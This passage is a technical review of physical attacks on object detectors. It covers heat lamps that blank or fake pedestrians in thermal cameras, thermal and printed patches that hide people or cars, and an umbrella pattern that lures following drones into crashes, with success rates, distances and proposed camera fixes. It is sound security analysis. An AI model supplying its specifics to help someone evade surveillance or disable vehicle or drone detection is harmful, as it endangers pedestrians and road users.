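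The team gave the lamp a human outline. The shape appeared darker than its surroundings, as a person colder than the street would, but the detectors often detected it as a pedestrian. In software tests on 3,749 images, the best versions of the shape made YOLOv5 detect a false pedestrian in 93.9% of images, YOLOv8 in 91.3% and Faster R-CNN in 100%. A figure crossing the road, with separate arms and legs, worked better than one facing the camera. The outline therefore seems to affect these detectors more than the figure's warmth does.

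Outdoors, the success rate varied with the camera and the conditions:

| Condition | T2S | XK-C130 | Boson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera still, night | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Camera still, day | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Robot, up to 10 km/h | at least 94.6% | at least 81% | at least 61% |
| Car, 40 km/h | at least 91.8% | at least 83.6% | at least 55.1% |

The daytime tests needed longer exposure to the lamp, because the surroundings were warmer and the false shape had to be darker to stand out.

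In the tests with moving vehicles, the team exposed the cameras to the lamp first, then drove the robot 120 m and the car 500 m. The tests therefore show that the false shape survives a drive, but not that a lamp beside the road could create one in the camera of a passing car. During the exposure, the lamp was only 50 cm from the T2S and XK-C130. The Boson can't focus that closely, so the team used a lamp 15 cm across at a distance of 3 m.

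Unlike a real obstacle, a false shape of this kind also stays at the same place and size in the image while the car moves. At 40 km/h, the image of a person standing 15 m ahead would double in height within 0.7 seconds. To a system that tracks objects over time, the burnt-in figure would look like someone moving ahead of the car at the car's speed. The study scored images individually, so it doesn't show whether such a system would brake for the figure.

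The paper also does not specify which version of the Boson the team tested, so it is unclear how the result applies to versions with and without a shutter. FLIR's datasheet recommends regular calibration with a shutter for the best image quality, but the camera also corrects the image based on movement in the scene, and a stationary lamp could become part of that correction.

### Reflections inside the lens

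Light from a bright source can bounce between the surfaces of a lens and form a second, fainter image. In an ordinary photograph, this flare usually takes the shape of the lens opening, often a polygon. Thermal cameras have round openings and lenses made of different materials. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the reflection in these cameras kept the shape of the heat source, so a human-shaped source produced an upside-down human shape elsewhere in the image.

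The reflection appears directly opposite the source, at the same distance from the optical centre of the image. If the centre is at (x_o, y_o) and the source at (x_s, y_s), the reflection is at

(2x_o − x_s, 2y_o − y_s)

For instance, in a 640 × 512 pixel image with its optical centre in the middle, a source at (420, 300) has its reflection at (220, 212).

According to the team's slides, only the Boson produced reflections strong enough to mislead a detector. In software tests, simulated reflections of an 80 °C source made each detector report a false pedestrian in at least 90% of images. Outdoors, with a 240 °C lamp 2 m from the camera, all three detectors reported the false pedestrian every time. At 1 m, where the reflection was larger, the night-time rates fell to 76% for YOLOv5 and 61% for YOLOv8 but stayed at 100% for Faster R-CNN.

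Movement weakened the effect considerably. When the robot approached the lamp from 2.5 m to about 1 m at 2.5 km/h, slower than walking pace, the success rate was 76% with Faster R-CNN, 28% with YOLOv5 and 24% with YOLOv8. As the camera moves, the lamp shifts in the image and the reflection shifts the opposite way.

A heat source also has to be larger to work from farther away. The lamp in these tests was 15 cm across, and the team estimates that one 30 cm across could produce a reflection of similar size from 4.5 m. By the same geometry, a source 20 m away would have to be well over a metre wide. A hot object of that size beside a road would be easy to notice, though a hot part of a large vehicle might stand out less.

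The reflection and the fading effect also interfere with each other, because a lamp hot enough to darken the whole scene darkens its own reflection too. The team set the Boson's plateau limit low to study reflections and high to test fading. The strongest results for the two failures therefore come from opposite settings, and a single Boson on the road would probably not be as vulnerable to both at once.

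### Does adding a colour camera help?

Some driving systems combine thermal and colour images so that one camera can make up for the other's weaknesses. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two such fusion models in software. They altered the thermal images to imitate the lamp's effects and left the colour images unchanged. One model, a version of Faster R-CNN, takes both images as a single input. The other, DAMSDet, analyses them separately and then chooses which features to rely on for each object.

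Faster R-CNN and DAMSDet both started with a mean average precision of at least 0.94 for pedestrians, far better than any of the detectors that used thermal images alone. With a 240 °C lamp 3 m away, simulated fading lowered that score by 0.80 for Faster R-CNN and by 0.31 for DAMSDet. For cars, the drops were only 0.10 and 0.18, respectively.

Faster R-CNN had a large drop even though the pedestrians were as visible as before in the colour images. The model had evidently learned to depend on the thermal image to find people. This is reasonable when people appear bright in almost every training image, but it leaves the model with few other ways to find them when they do not. DAMSDet, which can switch between the two sources, had a much smaller drop.

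False shapes from calibration misled DAMSDet in up to 56.4% of images and Faster R-CNN in up to 69.7%, lower than the rates for detectors that used only thermal images. (An appendix also gives 43.6% for DAMSDet, which is exactly 100 minus 56.4, so someone probably recorded the failure rate instead of the success rate.) Lens reflections succeeded more often, at 98.0% for DAMSDet and 91.1% for Faster R-CNN. A reflection adds a bright figure to the thermal image, and DAMSDet tends to rely on that image because colour cameras are expected to work poorly in the dark.

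FLIR's *Reducing Phantom Braking in ADAS with Thermal-Fused AI* presents thermal fusion as a way to prevent cars from braking for obstacles that do not exist. It addresses errors made by systems with ordinary cameras and radar, especially in poor light, and may well be right about those. But the fusion tests show that a thermal camera can also introduce false obstacles. Those tests were digital, and the team didn't take either fusion model outdoors.

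### Three proposed corrections

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a change to the camera's processing for each failure. To prevent fading, their equalization method detects the sharp spike that a very hot object adds to the count of raw values and excludes it when assigning shades. They tested this with a pedestrian standing beside the lamp, using 100 images at each of four distances. Faster R-CNN found the pedestrian in 96.3% of images at 20 m, 98.1% at 15 m, and all of them at 10 m and 5 m. Without the correction, according to the slides, it had not found the pedestrian in any image.

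The correction also left ordinary images largely intact. On 565 images containing harmless heat sources such as sunlit surfaces, its output had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to that of normal plateau equalization, where 1 means identical.

An attacker who knew about this correction could avoid producing a spike by using a larger source whose temperature varied gradually across it. The source's pixels would spread over many raw levels, and the camera might treat them as part of the scene. The team tested only the small, evenly hot lamp.

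The correction for false shapes tracks how long a pixel's estimated error keeps rising. If the estimate rises for too many images in a row, the camera stops updating that pixel until the estimate begins to fall. This removed the false shape from a recording made with the Boson. It hardly affected the image of a real pedestrian who stood in view for five minutes with the heat source present. Small body movements kept interrupting the rise, so the updates paused for only 3.6 seconds in total, and Faster R-CNN still detected the person with 92% confidence.

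But the feature that protects a real pedestrian could also help an attacker, since a fluctuating heat source might interrupt the rise too. Even without an attacker, there is a risk during warm-up. According to FLIR's datasheet, the Boson heats up rapidly in the first few minutes after it is switched on. Its pixels may then drift steadily in one direction because of the camera's own heat, and this is when they most need correction. The paper does not report a test during warm-up.

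The threshold for the Boson may also be too high. Bhupathiraju and colleagues set it at 600 images, which they treat as five seconds, but the datasheet gives a maximum of 60 images per second. At that rate, 600 images take ten seconds, so the camera would absorb heat for twice as long as intended before the correction began.

The third correction removes reflections by finding any area hotter than about 80 °C and darkening the area directly opposite it in the image. It suppressed every reflection in the outdoor recordings. People are far too cool to trigger it, so a pedestrian does not darken another part of the image.

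If a very hot object is on one side of the image and a pedestrian is at the matching point on the other, the correction might dim the pedestrian along with any reflection. An attacker could try to use this to hide someone, and a hot exhaust could cause it by accident. The published tests measured whether reflections disappeared, but not whether real objects in the same place stayed visible.

In their slides, Bhupathiraju and colleagues warn that fixing one of the three failures can make another worse. For example, better equalization keeps pedestrians visible next to a hot lamp, but it also makes the lamp's reflection more visible. They designed the corrections to work together for this reason, but they report testing each one only separately. An attacker facing only one correction could exploit a different failure.

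### What manufacturers have said and what cameras can already do

The team reported its findings to the makers of the tested cameras and was still waiting for replies when it wrote the paper. University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (March 2026) adds that the project's leader, Sara Rampazzi, does not expect any, because such companies are often secretive about their technology. That secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a newer camera is still vulnerable. The proposed corrections change the camera's internal processing, so a vehicle maker who buys a finished camera may not be able to add them.

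However, the Boson already has a setting that might prevent much of the fading. FLIR describes an "outlier cut" that lets equalization ignore unusually hot or cold parts of a scene. The 2021 datasheet calls this kind of setting "tail rejection" and gives its factory value as 0%, so the camera ignores nothing by default.

Even a small value of this setting should exclude a lamp like the one in the study. At 5 m, a lamp 10 cm across would cover about 100 pixels, or 0.03%, of the example camera's 640 × 512 image. A cut of 2% would remove about 6,500 of the hottest pixels from the calculation. To exceed that, an attacker would need a hot area about 80 cm across at the same distance. A pedestrian among the hottest 2% would turn plain white and lose internal detail, but would not fade into the background. Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not report testing this setting, which would be an easy and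 useful comparison for their own method.

Another option is to bypass equalization. FLIR's *Can auto-exposure be turned on and off in Boson?* explains that the camera can output its data before this step, and that the value for a given temperature then does not change when a hotter object enters the view. The detector would have to use those raw values, or the vehicle's own software would have to convert them in a way that a single hot object could not upset. False shapes from calibration and reflections from the lens would remain, because both enter the data before equalization.

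## Can heated or cooled materials hide a person or vehicle?

Warm, cold or metal-covered patches can hide a person or a car from a detector that works on thermal images. Researchers have shown this repeatedly with real cameras, mostly at 8 m or less, and success often falls steeply as the camera moves away. These materials change the radiation coming from the target, unlike heat lamps that disrupt a camera's processing. The published tests don't cover wind, which would weaken nearly all of these designs.

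### How a patch becomes a thermal pattern

The Stefan–Boltzmann law in its simplest form, εσT⁴, leaves out the infrared that a surface reflects from its surroundings. An opaque surface with emissivity ε reflects a share 1 − ε of the infrared that falls on it, so the total leaving each square metre is roughly

εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT_s⁴

where T is the temperature of the surface and T_s is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects.

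*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an emissivity of about 0.8 for a car's body and 0.1 for aluminium film. Suppose a body panel is at 40 °C and its surroundings are at 25 °C. By the formula, the bare panel looks like an ideal radiator at about 37 °C, and film stuck to it, at the same 40 °C, looks like one at about 27 °C. If the panel cools to 25 °C, both look 25 °C and the pattern disappears, unless the film reflects something colder, such as a clear sky.

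This limits an argument in *MEC-Patch*, which favours patterns that vary in emissivity because wind and weather disturb patterns that vary in temperature. Its simulated infrared images use only the first part of the formula, εσT⁴, and leave out reflection. That makes a low-emissivity material look cold even on an object no warmer than its surroundings. The paper justifies this by assuming that the object is warmer than its surroundings, which is reasonable for a hot bonnet but much less so for a car that has been parked all night. Its success rates of 53.5% to 59.0% across simulated snow, desert and city scenes are therefore probably too high for cold vehicles.

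### Why large, smooth shapes suit thermal cameras

Heat can't reproduce the fine texture of a printed patch, because it spreads sideways from warm areas to cold ones and softens every edge. Thermal cameras also have few pixels, so fine detail blurs together after a few metres. For these reasons, *Thermal Topology Collapse* argues for smooth, compact shapes.

A patch made of simple spots can weaken a thermal pedestrian detector almost as much as a finely detailed one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, first optimised a patch pixel by pixel in software. It cut the accuracy of the detector YOLOv3 by 74.57%, but it looked like grey noise that nobody could have reproduced with heat. They then measured how a single lit bulb looks to a thermal camera and found a round spot whose brightness fades from the centre, closely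 following a bell curve. A digital patch made of 22 such spots lowered average precision by 64.12%. The search only had to choose where the spots went, so it had nearly 1,000 times fewer numbers to adjust.

*AdvDyn* reports something similar for patterns made of squares. In digital tests, an 8 × 6 grid succeeded 74.91% of the time, and a coarser 6 × 4 grid's success rate was only about seven percentage points lower. A finer 11 × 9 grid did worse than either, which the paper attributes to the search tending to get stuck when it has more squares to set.

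### Early designs, 2021 to 2024

In the first of these attacks, Zhu and colleagues mounted bulbs on a 35 cm square of cardboard and filmed people carrying it at distances of 3 to 15 m, indoors and outdoors. The board lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 34.48%. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 14.91%, so covering part of the body accounted for over two-fifths of the effect.

Later designs blocked body heat instead of adding to it. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes clothing made from the insulating material aerogel, with a pattern like a QR code. The clothing took about 10 hours to make and reduced YOLOv3's detection performance by 64.6%. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), Wei, Yu and Huang replaced the code with a few plain pieces of aerogel and used a computer to choose their outline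 and position. From the front at 4 m, the patches hid a standing person in 94.67% of video frames. The rate fell to 77.25% at 6 m and to 76.70% when the person sat down.

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used warming and cooling pastes that people can wear under a coat. The pastes worked in more than 95% of cases at 1 m and 2 m, but in only 36% at 3 m and 31% at 4 m. They also fail when the wearer turns and the pastes go out of view.

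The 2024 car stickers were the first thermal attack on full-size cars. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers had previously tried such attacks only on model cars, which have no engine to warm them unevenly. With the engines running, stickers of aluminium film hid two real cars from Faster R-CNN in 91.49% of images, compared with 6.21% for stickers cut to random shapes. This is the most convincing comparison in the field because both sets were made of the same material and differed in design.

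### AdvDisplay: a panel that heats and cools

In *AdvDisplay*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a patch that can change its pattern after it is made, unlike all the patches described above. It is a 9 × 9 array of thermoelectric coolers, flat modules 4 cm across that pump heat from one face to the other. Reversing the current reverses the heat flow, so each module can warm or cool its outer face. Sensors measure each module's temperature, and a controller adjusts the current until the module reaches its target, between 20 and 50 °C.

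A pattern is thus a list of 81 temperatures. To find a good one, the computer draws a batch of random lists, adds each pattern to stored images, and notes how confident the detector still is that it sees a person. It then draws the next batch around the best lists of the last one, and adjusts how widely to spread its guesses in each direction. This method, known as CMA-ES, needs only the detector's confidence scores and no knowledge of its inner workings. It minimises

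L_obj + λ₁L_ht + λ₂L_ep

L_obj is the detector's confidence. L_ht adds up the temperature differences between neighbouring modules, because heat leaks across large differences and blurs them. L_ep adds up how far each module's temperature is from the air temperature, as a stand-in for electricity use. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

Making the panel practical weakened the attack. With L_obj alone, the pattern succeeded 59.6% of the time in digital tests and would have drawn an estimated 254 watts. With all three terms, it succeeded 48.2% of the time and the estimated draw fell to 196 watts. That is still a lot of power for something a person carries, since a 60 watt-hour laptop battery would run the panel for about 18 minutes.

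In the physical test, a volunteer held the panel 2 m from a small thermal camera, and YOLOv5 missed them 96.1% of the time. It still missed them at a high rate when they turned up to 30° to either side. The miss rate was 12.1% lower outdoors. Distance reduced it far more, to about 42% at 5 m.

The camera's resolution explains most of that fall. It has 160 × 120 pixels and a view roughly 55° wide. Each 4 cm module is about three pixels wide at 2 m but barely more than one at 5 m, so neighbouring modules merge. The pastes in *HOTCOLD Block* were tested with the same type of camera and failed at similar distances. A sharper camera might preserve the pattern at longer distances, but it would also show the person more clearly, so it could make the attack more or less effective.

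The test lacked an important comparison, because nobody held the panel switched off or set to random temperatures. The detector did find a second volunteer, who stood nearby holding nothing. But a panel 36 cm across would probably have hidden some of the body's warmth whatever it displayed, judging by the blank board in the bulb experiment. In the digital tests, random temperatures succeeded 29.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the optimised pattern.

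### UPPA: one cold pattern for many people

Many earlier patches suited one person in one pose, so the search had to be repeated for each new wearer. In March 2026, *Thermal Topology Collapse* introduced UPPA, a single pattern of cold patches intended to work on anyone.

The pattern starts as a 6 × 6 grid of blocks. The computer decides which blocks to use and how far to bend their edges. Each edge is a quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth arc that runs between two fixed corners and leans towards a third point:

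B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2t(1 − t)P₁ + t²P₂

P₀ and P₂ are the corners, P₁ is the control point that bends the curve, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the edge. P₁ can move only straight out from the middle of the edge, by at most 0.45 times the grid spacing. Beyond 0.5, neighbouring curves could collide and make the shape impossible to cut out.

The search uses particle swarm optimisation. Over ten rounds, it adjusts fifty candidate patterns, moving each towards the best design that candidate has reached so far and the best that any candidate has reached. The software stretches and shifts each pattern to imitate creased clothing and movement, then scores it on the whole set of images. Like AdvDisplay's search, this search needs only the detector's confidence.

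This search is quite small, and the results suggest that it misses better patterns. Random search reached 55.41% in the digital test, not far below the swarm's 62.42%. When the researchers allowed more flexible curves, success fell to between 39% and 47%. But these curves can reproduce the simpler ones exactly, so the best of them must work at least as well. The paper suggests that the extra freedom breaks up the cold areas, but a longer search might well have avoided that.

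In the physical test, a pedestrian wore the cold patches inside a transparent raincoat while a 384 × 288 pixel thermal camera filmed from several distances. The table shows the share of cases in which YOLOv3 missed the pedestrian.

| Distance | Images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m | 23 | 100% |
| 5.6 m | 31 | 100% |
| 6.0 m | 37 | 100% |
| 6.6 m | 33 | 96.77% |
| 7.2 m | 37 | 96.55% |
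| 7.8 m | 34 | 87.10% |
| 8.4 m | 37 | 85.29% |

The paper gives the overall rate as 92.59%, but the rates in the table average about 95%, with or without weighting by the number of images, so one of the figures must be slightly off. Either way, the pattern kept working at greater distances than AdvDisplay's did, though with a sharper camera and a different detector.

These results cover only one old detector. In digital tests, the method did better against Faster R-CNN, at 89.91%, but reached only 20.20% against DETR. DETR is a transformer, a type of network that compares all parts of an image with one another, which may help it find a person whose outline is broken up. The physical test also did not include the raincoat alone or patches in random positions for comparison.

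The patches stay at about 24 °C, which is colder than a warm body, and the software drew them in black, the coldest shade in the image. But on a winter night the outside of a coat can be well below 24 °C, and the patches would then look warm. The attack might still partly work, since white blocks succeeded 51.59% of the time in the digital test, but that test optimised the pattern for stored images rather than for outdoor use in cold weather.

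### AdvDyn: switching emissivity

*AdvDyn*, from October 2026, changes a panel's emissivity but not its temperature. The panel has 24 cells in a 6 × 4 grid. The cells are made of an electrochromic material, so a small voltage changes how they interact with radiation. Switching a cell changes its emissivity by 0.32, which makes it look 2 to 3 °C warmer or colder to a thermal camera.

By the formula at the start of this section, the apparent difference is roughly 0.32 times the temperature gap between the panel and its surroundings. A contrast of 2 to 3 °C therefore implies that the panel was 6 to 9 °C warmer than the surroundings it reflected. Switching the cells would change very little on a hot afternoon, when walls and pavements are as warm as clothing.

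The optimisation uses full access to the detector. It works on the features, the numbers that the network calculates for each part of the image before deciding what is there, rather than only lowering the final confidence score. It tries to make the patched person's features resemble those of the background rather than those of a person. (Read literally, the paper's two formulas reward the reverse, unless what it calls similarity is really a distance.) Each cell has to be in one of two states, but this type of search works by small adjustments, so the researchers let cells take values in between during the search, push those values towards 0 or 1, and round them at the end.

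The first tests used fixed patches made of aluminium foil and insulating tape. Indoors, at distances of 2 to 8 m and angles of up to 45°, these hid the wearer 94.45% of the time. Under similar conditions, the detector found 98.7% of people who wore no patch. Outdoors, the same general pattern hid the wearer 82.42% of the time among vegetation and 52.78% among buildings.

The researchers then made one pattern for vegetation and another for buildings, and tested each in both settings. The left columns show foil and tape, and the right columns show the switchable panel.

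| Pattern | Foil, vegetation | Foil, buildings | Panel, vegetation | Panel, buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for vegetation | 91.18% | 31.03% | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Made for buildings | 68.57% | 80.43% | 68.63% | 56.25% |

Among buildings, the wrong foil pattern succeeded only 31.03% of the time, compared with 52.78% for the general one, which is a good reason to want a patch that can change. The abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the panel's best result was 82.35%, and among buildings it failed nearly half the time even with the right pattern.

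Someone who spent equal time in both settings and always switched correctly would be hidden about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for someone who kept either pattern throughout. This gain is uncertain because the panel's percentages would fit samples of 51 images among vegetation and 48 among buildings. If the samples were that small, either improvement on its own could be due to chance. The panel also doesn't detect its surroundings, and the paper leaves automatic switching to future work.

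### Why some real tests beat the digital ones

Physical attacks usually do worse than their digital versions. Several thermal patches did better:

| Design | Detector | Digital test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming and cooling pastes | YOLOv5 | 40.4% | 96.6% at 2 m, 31.0% at 4 m |
| AdvDisplay | YOLOv5 | 48.2% | 96.1% at 2 m, about 42% at 5 m |
| UPPA | YOLOv3 | 62.42% | 92.59% |
| AdvDyn, foil and tape | YOLOv5 | 81.18% | 94.45% indoors |
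| Car stickers | Faster R-CNN | 96.31% | 91.49% |

The physical rates were probably higher because the tests were easier, not because the real materials were better than the ideal ones in the software. The digital tests used hundreds of street images, with people of different sizes and poses. The physical tests used a few volunteers, who mostly stood facing a nearby camera in a simple scene. Video frames taken a fraction of a second apart are also nearly identical, so 200 frames of one person standing still provide little more evidence than a handful would. The high physical rates show that these patches can work on a real camera, but they are poor estimates of how often a stranger on a busy street would go undetected.

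### What wind does to a warm or cold patch

Air carries heat away from a warm surface, and moving air does so faster. Newton's law of cooling gives the rate:

P = hA(T − T_air)

Here P is the heat lost in watts, A is the surface area, and h measures how readily the air takes up heat. In still air h is about 5 watts per square metre per degree, and in a breeze it can reach 25. A patch 20 cm square has an area of 0.04 m². If it is 10 °C warmer than the air, it loses about 2 watts in still air and up to 10 watts in a breeze.

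The patch also loses about 2.4 watts by radiation, both in still air and in the breeze. Li and colleagues leave radiation out of their power estimate because they say it matters only at high temperatures, but a patch like this loses more heat by radiation than it does to still air. With radiation included, the total loss is 4.4 watts in still air and 12.4 watts in the breeze.

A patch that can't increase its heat output cools in the breeze. If it produces a steady 4.4 watts, it drops from 10 °C above air temperature to about 3.5 °C above. Warming pastes and bulbs have this problem. Wind affects cold patches too, because it brings both the patch and the clothing around it closer to air temperature.

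AdvDisplay's controller can respond by increasing the current, which uses more power. If the whole panel were 30 °C warmer than the air, its front would lose about 19 watts to still air and 97 watts to the breeze. The real pattern mixes warm and cool modules, so the increase would be smaller, but the battery would still run down sooner.

Emissivity patches are less affected. Their edges stay sharp because heat can flow sideways without moving the pattern, and they need no power to stay warm. But their contrast depends on the wearer being warmer than the surroundings, and wind cools the wearer's clothes. For skin at 33 °C under light clothing, with the air and surroundings at 20 °C, a rough calculation puts the outside of the clothing about 7 °C above its surroundings in still air and about 4 °C above in the breeze. The AdvDyn panel's contrast would then drop from about 2.2 °C to 1.2 °C, which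 a thermal camera can still register. The person would also appear fainter, which could make them harder to detect with or without a patch.

Almost all the designs had some outdoor testing, but none of the papers gives results for a measured wind speed. Moving air may have contributed to AdvDisplay's 12.1% drop outdoors, along with sunlight and a more complicated background.

There is also little evidence on how the attacks hold up over time. The warming paste in the paste patches reportedly stays at about 53 °C for six hours and the cooling paste at 24 °C for four, while UPPA's patches reportedly last up to ten hours. These figures describe only the materials, and nobody reports retesting the detector several hours after the patches were put on.

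The car stickers come closest. Zhu and colleagues repeated their test after the engines had been off for an hour, and the attack's success rate fell only from 91.49% to 88.42%. The day was sunny and about 25 °C, so the bodywork may still have been warm, and film on a roof or bonnet would also have reflected the cold sky. Neither effect would help hide a car left overnight in an underground car park.

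## How do these attacks compare with printed patches?

Printed patches give an attacker more control than heated air does, and researchers have used a printed patch to make commercial drones crash. There is also strong outdoor evidence for heat lamps, but only against thermal cameras. Most thermal patches have worked only within about 8 m. Heated-air attacks have so far been shown only in digital tests. How easy an attack is to detect depends on the observer. A passer-by can't see the heat from a lamp, but the lamp may be the brightest object in a thermal image.

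### Stickers on signs and sheets on car roofs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports an early road test of black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In video filmed from a moving car, a classifier labeled the sign as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. The classifier only had to label a cropped picture of the sign, whereas a detector also has to find the sign in the scene.

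Cameras that look down from a height are harder to attack. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed sheets measuring 119 by 84 cm on car roofs. They filmed one street from a tenth floor, 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They measured the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence from 0 to 1 that a box contains an object.

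On the street, cars with a roof patch kept 20% to 34% of their normal score, whether parked or moving. In the car park, the three test cars kept 21%, 51% and 75%. One white car, parked in sunlight, kept 29% on the street and 75% in the car park. Greater height may explain part of that difference, but the camera and printed pattern also differed.

An attack hides a car only if it lowers the detector's score below the threshold, which the team set at 0.5. A car that normally scored 0.91 would drop to 0.26 if it kept 29% of its score, and the detector would miss it. If it kept 75%, it would score 0.68 and the detector would still find it.

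*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, from June 2026, contains no new field results. Its table of physical results repeats all 11 of Du and colleagues' values, its frame totals match theirs, and the caption cites their study. Its software tests are new, and in them the benefit of optimising the patch depends heavily on the measure used. The detector's mean average precision was 56.2% on unaltered images and 6.0% with an optimised roof patch. A random pattern in the same place lowered it to 20.0%, so covering the roof was enough to cause nearly three-quarters of the drop. Optimisation made a much larger difference to the objectness score, which fell by 73% with the optimised patch and 29% with the random one.

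The paper also concludes that preparing a patch for bad weather doesn't help, but only its objectness scores support this. Patches optimised with simulated rain, fog and snow were weaker by that measure than patches optimised without weather, yet they lowered mean average precision further in all six comparisons.

Both studies also tested strips laid on the ground around a car. In software, the strips lowered the objectness score more than roof patches did. Outdoors they did worse, leaving two cars with 43% and 75% of their original scores. A roof patch moves with the car, but strips on the ground work only if the car stays in the right place between them.

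### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues attacked drones that automatically follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person and tries to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward, because a smaller box normally means the person has moved away. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone. The tracking software then draws its box around a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person.

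The distance at which the drone stops follows from simple geometry. At the starting distance d₀, a person of size s_h produces a box proportional to s_h/d₀. If the false box covers a fraction r of an umbrella of size s_u, its size at distance d is proportional to r·s_u/d. The drone stops when the two are equal:

d = r (s_u/s_h) d₀

If the umbrella and the person appear equally large and the false box is a quarter as wide as the umbrella, a drone that starts at 12 m stops at 3 m. The paper treats r as a ratio of lengths in this derivation but as a ratio of areas elsewhere. A box with a quarter of the area is half as wide, so if r is a ratio of areas, the drone would stop at 6 m.

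A single small target in the pattern can pull the drone only a limited distance, because the box grows back to its original size as the drone approaches. The team therefore optimised some patterns over a simulated approach, so that the box would keep shrinking at close range. They tested these on the ground, carrying the drone towards the umbrella until the box regained its starting size. From seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m, these patterns brought the drone within 0.5 m every time with both of the tracking models they were made for, while the simpler patterns never did. The paper also reports 100% success at bringing the drone within 9 m, but some trials started closer than that.

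The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. It came within 9 m, close enough for a net gun, in six flights, and within 6 m in three of them. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which are lighter and normally follow from only about 2 m, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. With so few flights, the true rates are uncertain, and six successes in ten would fit an underlying rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

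Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. It had one of the simpler patterns, which resembles a standing person and was not optimised for a long approach. The resemblance probably helped, since unfamiliar tracking software is also likely to respond to a human shape.

These flights are unusually strong evidence because the error changed what the aircraft did. Bhupathiraju and colleagues drove thermal cameras towards a heat lamp at 40 km/h, but ran the detectors on the recorded images, so the errors did not affect the driving.

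### The four kinds of attack side by side

In the table, "untested" means that none of these studies measured the property.

| | Printed patch | Heated air | Heat source in view | Thermal patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras affected | Visible-light; thermal if sunlight warms the ink unevenly | Both | Thermal | Thermal; some designs add a visible pattern |
| Control over the outcome | High: can hide an object, change its label or shrink a tracking box | Low: mostly random errors | High for false shapes; fading affects the whole image | Moderate: hides a person or car |
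| Working distance | Up to 60 m from the air; 12 m against a flying drone | Untested on a detector; strongest near the lens | Fading: 5 to 20 m, and from 50 m in a driving test; false shapes: up to 3 m | Mostly up to 8 m |
| Duration | As long as the print is in view | While the heat is on, but the pattern keeps changing | Fading: while the lamp is in view; false shapes: minutes afterwards | Hours for pastes; about 18 minutes for a heated panel on a laptop battery |
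| Power | None | Untested on a detector; one optical experiment used a 1,500-watt heater and 36 candles | About 90 watts (estimate) | None to about 200 watts |
| Preparation | Optimise a pattern and print it | Position a heat source; the exact distortion is beyond control | Learn how the camera processes images; no optimised pattern needed | Optimise a layout and build it |
| Wind and weather | Worked in sun and shade; rain and fog tested only in software | Untested; wind would move the hot air | Worked by day and night; wind and rain untested | Worked outdoors; measured wind untested |
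| Evidence left behind | The print | The heater, while it is there, and wavering in recorded video | The lamp, and a bright spot in recorded images | The clothing, board or panel |
| Strongest test so far | Outdoor, with commercial drones in flight | Digital | Driving at 40 km/h | Outdoor, with people and full-size cars |

A disc-shaped lamp 10 cm across at 240 °C radiates about 28 watts from its front. Radiation from the back and heat lost to the air bring the total to roughly 90 watts, which a portable battery could supply for about an hour.

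A heat lamp has one practical advantage over a print: it acts on the camera before any detector processes the image. The same lamp worked against three different detectors. A printed pattern usually works best on the model it was made for. When Xie and colleagues tried their long-approach patterns on other tracking models, the average success rate fell from 53.6% to 4.0%. The simpler patterns still had a 13.1% success rate. However, the lamp's success depends on the camera, as the weaker results on the XK-C130 showed.

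Aaryan and Zhou rate the heat lamp, the bulb board and the wearable pastes equally high for ease of deployment. That seems too high for the pastes, since Wei and colleagues found that they usually failed at 3 m or more. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 3 m in about a quarter of a second, so whether a detector sees the wearer matters mainly at longer distances. Zhu and colleagues' bulb board costs about $5 and worked at longer range. The pastes move with the wearer, however, whereas Aaryan and Zhou point out that the board is better suited to a fixed position.

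### Would a bystander notice?

Passers-by can see a printed patch but may have no reason to question it. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti so that they would seem ordinary. Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, and 78.6% said an umbrella on a dry day wouldn't seem abnormal. Only 5.9% found the attack pattern suspicious, although about 13% found it eye-catching.

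The survey probably understates how conspicuous the attack would be. The drones were easier to fool when the person crouched to hide their whole body behind the umbrella. Someone doing this while aiming the umbrella at a drone would attract more attention than someone just carrying one.

People would hardly notice the heat lamp's warmth. They could see the lamp, but it is small enough to overlook beside a road. The false-pedestrian attacks used a lamp with a human outline, which would look odder at close range.

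Thermal patches vary most in how noticeable they are. A coat can cover pastes, but a board of lit bulbs or a panel 36 cm across is hard to miss. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing with a hidden pattern that appears within 50 seconds of heating. Once the pattern appeared, the clothing evaded both visible-light and infrared detection more than 80% of the time. The wearer can look ordinary on the way to a camera, but anyone watching could see the pattern appear.

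Hot air is invisible, though people can see it shimmer against a detailed background. They are more likely to notice the burner or heater that produces it.

### Would a second sensor show it?

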